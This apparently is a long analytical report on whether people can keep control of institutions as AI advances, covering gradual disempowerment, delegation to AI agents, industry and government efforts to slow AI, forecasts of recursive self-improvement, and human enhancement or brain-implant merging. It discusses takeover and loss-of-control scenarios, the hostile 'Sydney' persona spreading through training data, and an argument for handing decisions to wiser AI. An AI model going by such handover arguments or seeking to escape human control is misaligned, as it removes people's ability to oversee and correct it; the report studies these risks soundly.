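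Levy accepted that machines might acquire culture and become more capable than people. He thought they would then have a reason to keep people thinking, because groups reason better when their members disagree. Most people find flaws in someone else's theory more quickly than in their own. Recent evidence supports the premise that machines lack variety. Idrissi notes that different models' errors are not independent, and *Form Without Function* found that Moltbook's agents had much the same identities and vocabulary, which it attributes to the underlying models.

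The conclusion is less certain, since Levy concedes that machines might be able to simulate diversity. Even if they could not, they might need only a few thousand human critics, which would do little for everyone else.

Sameness can also be an advantage. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers uploaded minds that accept deletion as long as other copies carry on their shared aims. An organisation could test one such mind thoroughly, save it, and make as many copies as it needed. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its values would have no time to drift. Billions of copies could cooperate without courts or contracts, because none would gain by cheating the others.

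Shulman thinks such copies could enforce treaties. Two hostile states could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search both countries for forbidden technology. Regularly restoring the inspectors to their saved state would stop them from taking military secrets home. These inspectors could make an illegal embryo clinic much easier to detect than it is now, but using them would require allowing uploading first.

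Companies already run many identical copies of language models, though these are not uploads. The experiments suggest that identical copies do not automatically keep behaving alike. In one of the groups that Ashery and colleagues studied, a single stubborn agent converted all the others, and *MoltNet* found that agents departed further from their assigned characters the more they interacted. Shulman's remedy of frequent resets would limit this drift. But a copy that is reset also loses what it has learned unless it leaves notes for its successors, and those notes could carry the drift. A population of copies may therefore have to give up some unity to accumulate knowledge.

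### What machines still get from people

Machines have produced important new knowledge, so the first part of Moravec's claim is now true. They can also pass conventions and preferences to one another, although the experiments showing this involve letters and favourite animals. Checked proofs let machines build on each other's results, but no one has yet documented a long chain of discoveries that machines developed among themselves. Mathematicians are already struggling with the volume of new proofs, and they could fall behind even if they could understand each one.

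The remaining part, that machines could do all this without people, has the least support. OpenAI's staff helped write up the August results, and Alpöge was working with the models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. People also do much of the selecting. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people shape how machines behave by choosing among AI systems. No population of machines makes its own chips or runs its own power stations. A machine culture that people cannot understand could therefore arrive well before one that can survive without people.

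## Whether machines could displace human control, and whether people can prevent it

People could lose control of their institutions long before machines can manage without people. For example, a company could let AI set its prices, choose its suppliers and hire its staff while still depending on human electricians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control this way even if no machine sought power. Firms, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to replace people in one task after another, without anyone choosing the overall result.

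### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people's work, money and cooperation, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

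For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Shops sell coffee because people who earn wages want to drink it. If AI does the work more cheaply, people will lose their wages, and firms will sell to whoever still has money, which might be other automated firms. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, so their skills may decline before machines can fully replace those workers.

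States depend on their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push governments into building schools and extending the vote. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

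Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined everyone who believed it used to die out with its believers. If machines write, spread and increasingly consume culture, a harmful idea could thrive without human believers. An early example is "Sydney", a hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

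Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as good, so people can't count on the state to correct the economy or on culture to correct the state. For example, companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens then depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on them.

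In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, much like the losing side in Bostrom's evolutionary argument. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. So rising wages in the next few years would not refute the argument.

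### Whether owners, voters and advisers would stay in charge

Some of the strongest objections come from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. The first is that people own the machines. If human labour became worthless, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AIs somehow earned and kept wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%.

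Suppose AIs earned 80% of all income. A 50% tax on that income, paid out to people, would raise the human share from 20% to 60%. Two thirds of what people received would then come from the government, which would need some reason to keep paying. Private ownership would protect a minority, since the richest tenth of American households hold about nine tenths of the stock that households own. The notes accept that economic power would become very concentrated, and deny only that all humans would lose it.

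The notes make a similar point about politics. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, these people would learn that they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, as the fishers of Alanya did. The notes give a rough guess that everyone losing power to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

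The figure is only a guess, but the objection behind it is sound. Kulveit and colleagues explain in some detail how ordinary citizens would lose influence, but hardly explain how a president with a loyal automated army would lose it. Their argument is therefore much stronger as a warning that most people could lose influence than as a warning that everyone could. That is still a serious worry, since someone with no income, vote or labor to withhold may not care much whether machines or their owners make the decisions.

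Aligned AI might also give ordinary people more control. An agent could read every bill before parliament, explain to its user how each would affect them, and object on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing such delegates. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, however, predicts that people would willingly give more and more power even to AI aligned with its user. Whether aligned AI would help people keep control probably depends on why they give it up. If they don't understand the consequences, a truthful adviser would help. But if a manager gives up control because rival firms already have, the adviser can only confirm that the firm will lose its customers if it holds out. The manager then needs an agreement with the rivals. AI might help to negotiate one, or to check that everyone keeps it, as Shulman's copied inspectors would.

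The notes also suggest waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This is reasonable as long as people can still act by the time they understand the problem, but they may have lost some ways of acting by then. For example, workers can't use a strike to apply pressure once nobody needs their work.

Others doubt that losing control would be so bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), pointed out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens of states that needed citizens, which protected them. People whom no institution needed would not have that protection. Another argument for a handover, from the notes, is that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a better and wiser AI decide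 could be a grave mistake.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that all these scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. People might interrupt it, but they have already handed some control to machines.

### What people have already handed over

AI developers have delegated the most work to AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

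Code output is a poor measure of research progress, though, because a company can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research progress directly. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

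The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also had the right to redact the report, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But there is little doubt that the pace has increased. People still run the process, and Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding.

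Outside the laboratories, delegation to AI is more recent and less extensive. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. On 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Because setting up an agent is easy, that figure is weak evidence of how many people let one spend their money.

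In November, AI leaders began to argue publicly about where delegation to AI should end. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how common the view is. Amodei himself said publicly in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to human scientists. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

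Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

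The dispute is about who should make which decisions, a less profound question than the phrase "free will" suggests, and everyone involved sells systems that make some of those decisions. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but is open to letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. In the remarks that started the argument, Wang and Altman did not say which decisions they would leave to AI.

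### Delegation that people can take back

Whether people can reverse a decision to hand something over to AI may matter more than whether the AI governs or merely performs a task. A city that used AI to judge parking appeals would be letting it govern people in a small way, but could go back to human judges the following week. Building the next AI model is a task, but handing it over to AI may be the hardest decision to reverse. If one model designs its successor and people cannot check the successor's values, they may have no trustworthy system to return to.

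Most current delegation is easy to reverse. A user can disconnect a Dot from a bank account in a minute, but cannot recall emails it has already sent. Anthropic could stop using Claude to write code tomorrow, but its engineers would have to maintain a large body of code they did not write. That would be slow and expensive, and the expense grows every month.

Lost skills make it even harder to stop relying on machines. If a profession stops training newcomers and 5% of its remaining members leave each year, it will shrink to half its size in under 14 years. How much this matters depends on how long the skill takes to learn. If everyone in a country forgot how to drive, they could relearn it in a summer, but training a new generation of surgeons would take well over a decade.

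Other steps would be nearly permanent. A company that publishes a model's trained weights cannot recall the copies. A law that let AI systems own property would create owners who could spend money to keep the law in place. A government that replaced its soldiers and police with machines might be unable to reverse the decision if the machines, or whoever controlled them, resisted, because it would have nobody left to enforce the reversal. None of these steps requires superintelligence, and companies already publish model weights regularly.

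### Six attempts at restraint

Unlike enhancement so far, AI offers a large advantage to whoever gets ahead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that slows down alone risks losing its part of that market, but if all the companies agreed to slow down, their relative positions would stay much the same. The efforts to slow AI since 2025 therefore show how collective restraint works when each participant has a strong incentive to keep going.

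| | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | nobody | asks for a conditional ban | nobody |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | nobody | asks for ways to pace AI development | nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | six companies, voluntarily | safety teams, audits and board oversight | auditors whom the companies hire |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | nobody, unless Congress adopts it | tests, waiting periods, and limits on risky training | government, outside testers, evaluators inside the companies |
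| Anthropic's own waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic, voluntarily | 14 days before a new model helps to improve later ones | mainly Anthropic, though METR assesses its safety practices |
| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | two governments, loosely | a hotline for AI incidents and further talks | no known inspections |

The Statement on Superintelligence, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to forgoing a technology in the sense this report considers. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In a poll of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the institute, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven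 safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want permanent abstention, so it does not show majority support for either. The institute was also campaigning for the answer it got, and answers to questions about gene editing changed a great deal with the wording. But only an enormous wording effect could hide majority support for the option that only 5% chose. Developers still kept building more capable models because the public had no law to enforce and no say in the companies' plans.

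In June 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request suggests that the signatories did not think governments could yet control the pace.

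In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. But White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, describes policymakers around the world struggling to find a consensus.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding". The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for their controls are due a month later. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)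 reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The accord does not slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still make later restraint easier, because auditors already familiar with a company could check whether it was obeying a limit on how fast it develops AI. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and nobody has yet explained what would happen to a company that ignored them.

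*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable) to help improve the next. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days and has postponed training its next model from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

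The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a rough measure of how much of this restraint depends on rivals doing the same, as in the two-state game. (Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says that the wait may grow.)

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He assumes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away once recursive self-improvement begins, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

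The true delay would be even shorter, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In 14 days the old model does work that the new one would have done in a little over nine, so each wait would set research back by less than five days, or about four weeks over six generations. Waits of 60 to 90 days would set it back by four to six months in total, which might be long enough for people to notice that something was going wrong but probably not to fix it.

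Nobody knows whether Congress will adopt any of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, so that may change. Karpf thinks the industry should not write its own rules, least of all the leading company. He has a point, since a waiting period would also stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic, but a rule that benefits the leader can still reduce the danger.

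No American law would bind China. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. After they met again in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The hotline could prevent an accident from turning into a war, but it does not commit either side to slowing AI development.

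### Why AI might be easier to restrain than enhancement

Sandberg found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities. Training a leading AI model needs some of the largest ever built, data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. An inspector could count the chips as they left the factory and ask each owner what they were for, but could not do anything similar for embryo tests or stimulant pills.

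There are also few companies to persuade, and several of their leaders have said publicly that they would like to slow down. If each would prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race, they are in an assurance game and might need only a credible system of inspection. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects cases of people and groups who have already refused or reshaped AI. These refusals show that individuals have a choice, but they do little to slow the laboratories.

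The first argument against restraint is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one may fall more slowly. Still, as costs fall, a limit that covers five companies today might soon have to cover hundreds.

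Open models make this worse, because anyone can download and run them. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. If the leading American developers alone stopped, the others could catch up within a year or so, unless they had been relying on the leaders' discoveries. The accord's signatories disagree about this too. Parekh reports that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

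Military value may be the largest obstacle. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Vinge wrote nearly the same thing in 1993. Mills quotes Amodei as saying that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with any limit on AI's influence. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least control.

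Governments could verify a slowdown by tracing chips, but being able to verify it doesn't make rival governments want it. A treaty on training large models looks more enforceable than almost any ban on enhancement, as long as the United States and China both think it serves their interests and agree to it before the technology becomes much cheaper.

### How little time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

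Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after the first scientific warning about CFCs in 1974, even though they had cheap substitutes to offer. If the forecast is right, they have about one year to agree on AI, and the minimum standards under the White House accord will take up the first two months.

The forecast could easily be wrong. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and METR's wide range for Anthropic shows how uncertain such estimates are. Much of the evidence for a speed-up also comes from tasks with clear answers, and many research tasks don't have them. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's report to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement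 could be less than a year away. He adds that the laboratories could still choose to stop.

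## Whether enhanced people would keep control better than unenhanced people

Some of those who most expect AI to outgrow human control oppose giving up human enhancement, because they think unenhanced people would have little chance against superhuman machines. They disagree about how enhancement would help. Elon Musk and Sam Altman want people to merge with AI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop AI development and raise people clever enough to make AI safe. Critics of both plans think enhanced people would lose control just as surely.

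### The case for merging

Musk says in Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and that AI could do the same to people. He wants Neuralink to achieve "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" so that nobody has a monopoly on intelligence. He argues that even harmless AI would leave people behind, but that with a brain interface "we can actually go along for the ride" (Fortune, 2022).

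Musk's argument depends on the speed of communication. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he imagined an AI that communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second talking to a person who manages a few bits per second. For the AI, he said, this would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within about five years.

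Altman argued for merging with AI in a 2017 essay, "The Merge". He wrote that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and thought it better for humans and AI to be on one team. He used "merge" loosely enough to include close friendship with a chatbot.

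Altman also wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. FAI's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to go beyond human limits describe these developments as a contest, but almost always as inevitable too. Altman is in a good position to make his prediction come true, since he runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs to develop the interfaces.

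Neuralink's stated mission is to restore independence to patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Neither statement mentions keeping AI under control, although "agency" comes close.

Merge Labs has raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The company hopes to use ultrasound, which reaches several centimetres into the brain, while implanted electrodes reach a few millimetres. Special proteins inside the neurons would make their activity easier to detect. The company has not said how it would get the proteins into the neurons, but it would probably need a gene therapy, and no existing one spreads widely enough through the brain. It will start with patients,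 and its co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

### The slowest part of the system

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding. A device outside the body can provide most of the same benefits and is easier to replace. He also argued that faster input to the brain would not help much, which fits the later estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second. People also could not download knowledge directly, because brains do not store concepts in a shared format.

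Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for human enhancement, is also unimpressed by implants. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he calls brain–computer interfaces "weaksauce" because nobody knows how to write software that would help a brain solve difficult problems. He sees more promise in linking distant parts of the brain to each other, but guesses that this would take over a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

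Musk's own figures also weaken his argument. If an AI produces a trillion bits in one second, a person with an implant that receives a megabit per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to take them in. That is much faster than the 3,000 years it would take at 10 bits per second, but still far too slow to keep up with the AI.

Suppose a person and an AI share a task in which the AI's part takes one minute and the person's takes nine. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the task still takes 9.1 minutes. An implant that doubles the person's speed cuts this to 4.6 minutes. If the AI can also do the person's part in negligible time, a rival firm that leaves the person out finishes in six seconds. Competition would favour that firm, as it favours the mindless outsourcers in Bostrom's scenario. Brains do not get faster each year, and faster implants delay this outcome only if they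 improve as quickly as the AI does.

Musk answers this in the podcast by suggesting that people could remain useful as a "source of will". The cortex, which plans, is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, which handles drives such as hunger and sex, yet much of the cortex's activity serves those drives. AI might serve human wishes in the same way.

The comparison does show that a less intelligent part can direct a more intelligent one, even through a slow connection, since approving or rejecting a plan takes only one bit. But the cortex is physically bound to one limbic system, while an AI could run without a person. The AI would therefore have to be built to serve human wishes, which is the problem that AI safety researchers are trying to solve. An implant would not solve it, and if researchers did, people could give the AI instructions by keyboard.

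An implant could even leave people with less control. Fortune points out that superintelligent machines could use a two-way connection to control people. Bublitz and colleagues explain that such influence would be hard to resist because the signals would bypass the senses and the brain's normal processing of sensory input. People would therefore have much less control over these signals than over an advertisement or a persuasive chatbot.

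### Whether a merged person is still human

Another objection is that a merge would not preserve human control even if it worked, because the people in control would no longer be human. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that humanity would disappear completely even in the outcome Altman considers good. The Nation (2026) similarly complains that, until very recently, Altman did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

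One reply is that people have always made their tools part of themselves. Musk says that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg. Bublitz and colleagues report that many philosophical accounts treat a device that works together with the body as becoming part of the person, like an organ. Nobody thinks Casey Harrell became less human when he began speaking through electrodes, and they clearly give him more control over his life.

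Harrell decides what to say, though, and his device carries out that decision, whereas some future implants would adjust the brain without waiting for the user to decide anything. If the device recommends one thing and its user wants another, the user is in control only if he can overrule it or switch it off. This test fails if the device can change what he wants, because he would then sincerely agree with it. Asking whether he would have accepted the change beforehand would help but not settle the question, since education also gives people values they would not have chosen as children.

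The manufacturer might also control the AI. Bublitz and colleagues worry about app stores for the brain and monthly subscriptions for mental abilities. They would apply a principle that emerged from the abolition of slavery, that nobody may own another person's body or any part of it. Without such a rule, a merge could leave humans in charge of the AI, but they might be the manufacturer's owners instead of the enhanced person.

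### Cleverer people before cleverer machines

The AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, explains why they favour enhancing people. They think the problem of aligning AI can be solved but is too hard for today's researchers. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own biases well enough to know when a solution would really work.

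Many AI researchers would rather leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to AI, which has just solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody could check the answer, because no program can confirm that an alignment plan is safe the way a proof checker can confirm a theorem. An AI clever enough to produce such a plan might also already be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would trust enhanced people more because such people would still have human brains and emotions.

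Benson-Tilsen's survey explains how to produce enhanced people. He wants many people with an IQ of 205, which is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has. He thinks gene editing in adult brains could add two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the edits would miss many cells. He therefore prefers to start with a cell from which a baby can develop.

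His calculation assumes a genetic score that explains at least a ninth of the variation in IQ. If laboratories could select or edit cells until their score was 10 standard deviations above average, the expected gain in IQ would be 10 × √(1/9), which is about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is about half the gain he wants. If the children's IQs varied as much as everyone else's, roughly one in 8,000 would reach 205. Like Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, this calculation assumes that the additive model holds far above the normal range.

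Laboratories can't yet do this. Benson-Tilsen estimates that one method would take a few months and cost about $100,000, but it would need cultured cells to divide much as cells do when they form sperm or eggs. The main obstacle is that an embryo's DNA must carry the right chemical marks, which help determine which genes are active, and scientists don't fully understand how to reproduce them.

The embryo selection that clinics sell today is far weaker. If it raised the IQs of 100,000 babies by 5.2 points each, about 13 of them would have an IQ above 160, instead of about three. The ten extra people might be very valuable, but they would not be the new kind of researcher that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

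### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

One objection to enhancement is that some enhanced people would build dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), calls this objection valid but thinks the benefits are probably larger. He argues that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Understanding matters even more with AI because researchers who build a dangerous system by mistake may not get a second try.

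Persson and Savulescu started from almost the same premise but concluded that cognitive enhancement was dangerous, because it would let more people cause great harm. Their argument is strongest for weapons that only a few people are clever enough to build. If today's researchers can already build dangerous AI, greater intelligence adds less to the danger and helps more with the harder task of making AI safe. Benson-Tilsen therefore has the better case on AI, though not necessarily on germ weapons.

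Still, more intelligence could speed up work on dangerous AI as well as work on making it safe. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 10 years away and a way to make it safe is 40 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 5 and 20 years. The gap would shrink from 30 years to 15, but the dangerous AI would still come first, so enhancement would help only if something else delayed that AI for those 15 years.

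Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, an argument that Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. But he gives no argument for the first claim, which is doubtful because less intelligent people might take centuries longer to invent AI.

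He also argues that fewer people would want to gamble on AI to cure diseases if millions of brilliant people were already curing them. Cleverer developers might also recognise the danger sooner, although he admits that very clever people can deceive themselves. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that cleverer people might be better at designing treaties, presumably including one on AI.

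Enhanced people might also be dangerous themselves. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, considers plans that could eventually produce people with IQs in the 300s, in effect a successor species, and thinks aligning them looks harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want much smaller changes, made slowly, in people who are already visibly kind and who work in well-designed institutions. They concede that fear of a power grab is reasonable. Their reply is convincing for people slightly cleverer than von Neumann, but less convincing for people several steps of enhancement later.

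### How long AI would have to wait

A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would be born by 2028 and could begin a research career at 22, in 2050. The gene therapy organisations have proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which would end in 2035, so a child edited after that could start work in about 2058. Both would then need time to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of years or decades, and ten years is a fairly optimistic guess.

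Implants can be used without waiting for anyone to grow up, but they must first be tested in trials. In November 2026 American regulators let Neuralink begin its first pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work and that the implant remains experimental.

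Musk told the podcast that it might be time to consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used implants for years with minimal risk. A competitor's chief executive told The Debrief in January that high-volume production realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. If Neuralink treated 300 patients in 2028, 1,000 in 2029 and 2,000 in 2030, and then waited five years, it would meet Musk's condition in about 2036. To meet its 2030 target for a healthy volunteer, the company would have to relax that condition or treat the first volunteers as an experiment.

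The table shows how many years AI would have to be delayed to allow time for each plan. The first forecast is from the AI Futures Project. The other two represent "a decade or two", a timeline from an objection that Benson-Tilsen answers in his *FAQ*. The objection is that AI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help. The comparison is rough because the forecasts concern somewhat different abilities.

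| Plan | Ready in about | Wait if AI is due in 2027 | Wait if due in 2036 | Wait if due in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants for healthy people, on Musk's condition | 2036 | 9 years | none | none |
| Implants that enhance cognition, on GESDA's forecast | 2050 | 23 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| Embryos selected in 2027, plus ten years of research | 2060 | 33 years | 24 years | 14 years |
| Embryos edited after the moratorium, plus ten years of research | 2068 | 41 years | 32 years | 22 years |

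The first row is much too favourable to merging because it gives only the date when healthy people could start getting implants. The Debrief's source thought production could eventually reach tens of thousands a year. At 50,000 a year, it would take nearly 70 years to reach 1% of Americans. Only a small minority would be merged with AI, which is close to the monopoly Musk says he wants to prevent. Merge Labs hopes to build a device that needs no surgery, which could spread much faster, but nobody has one.

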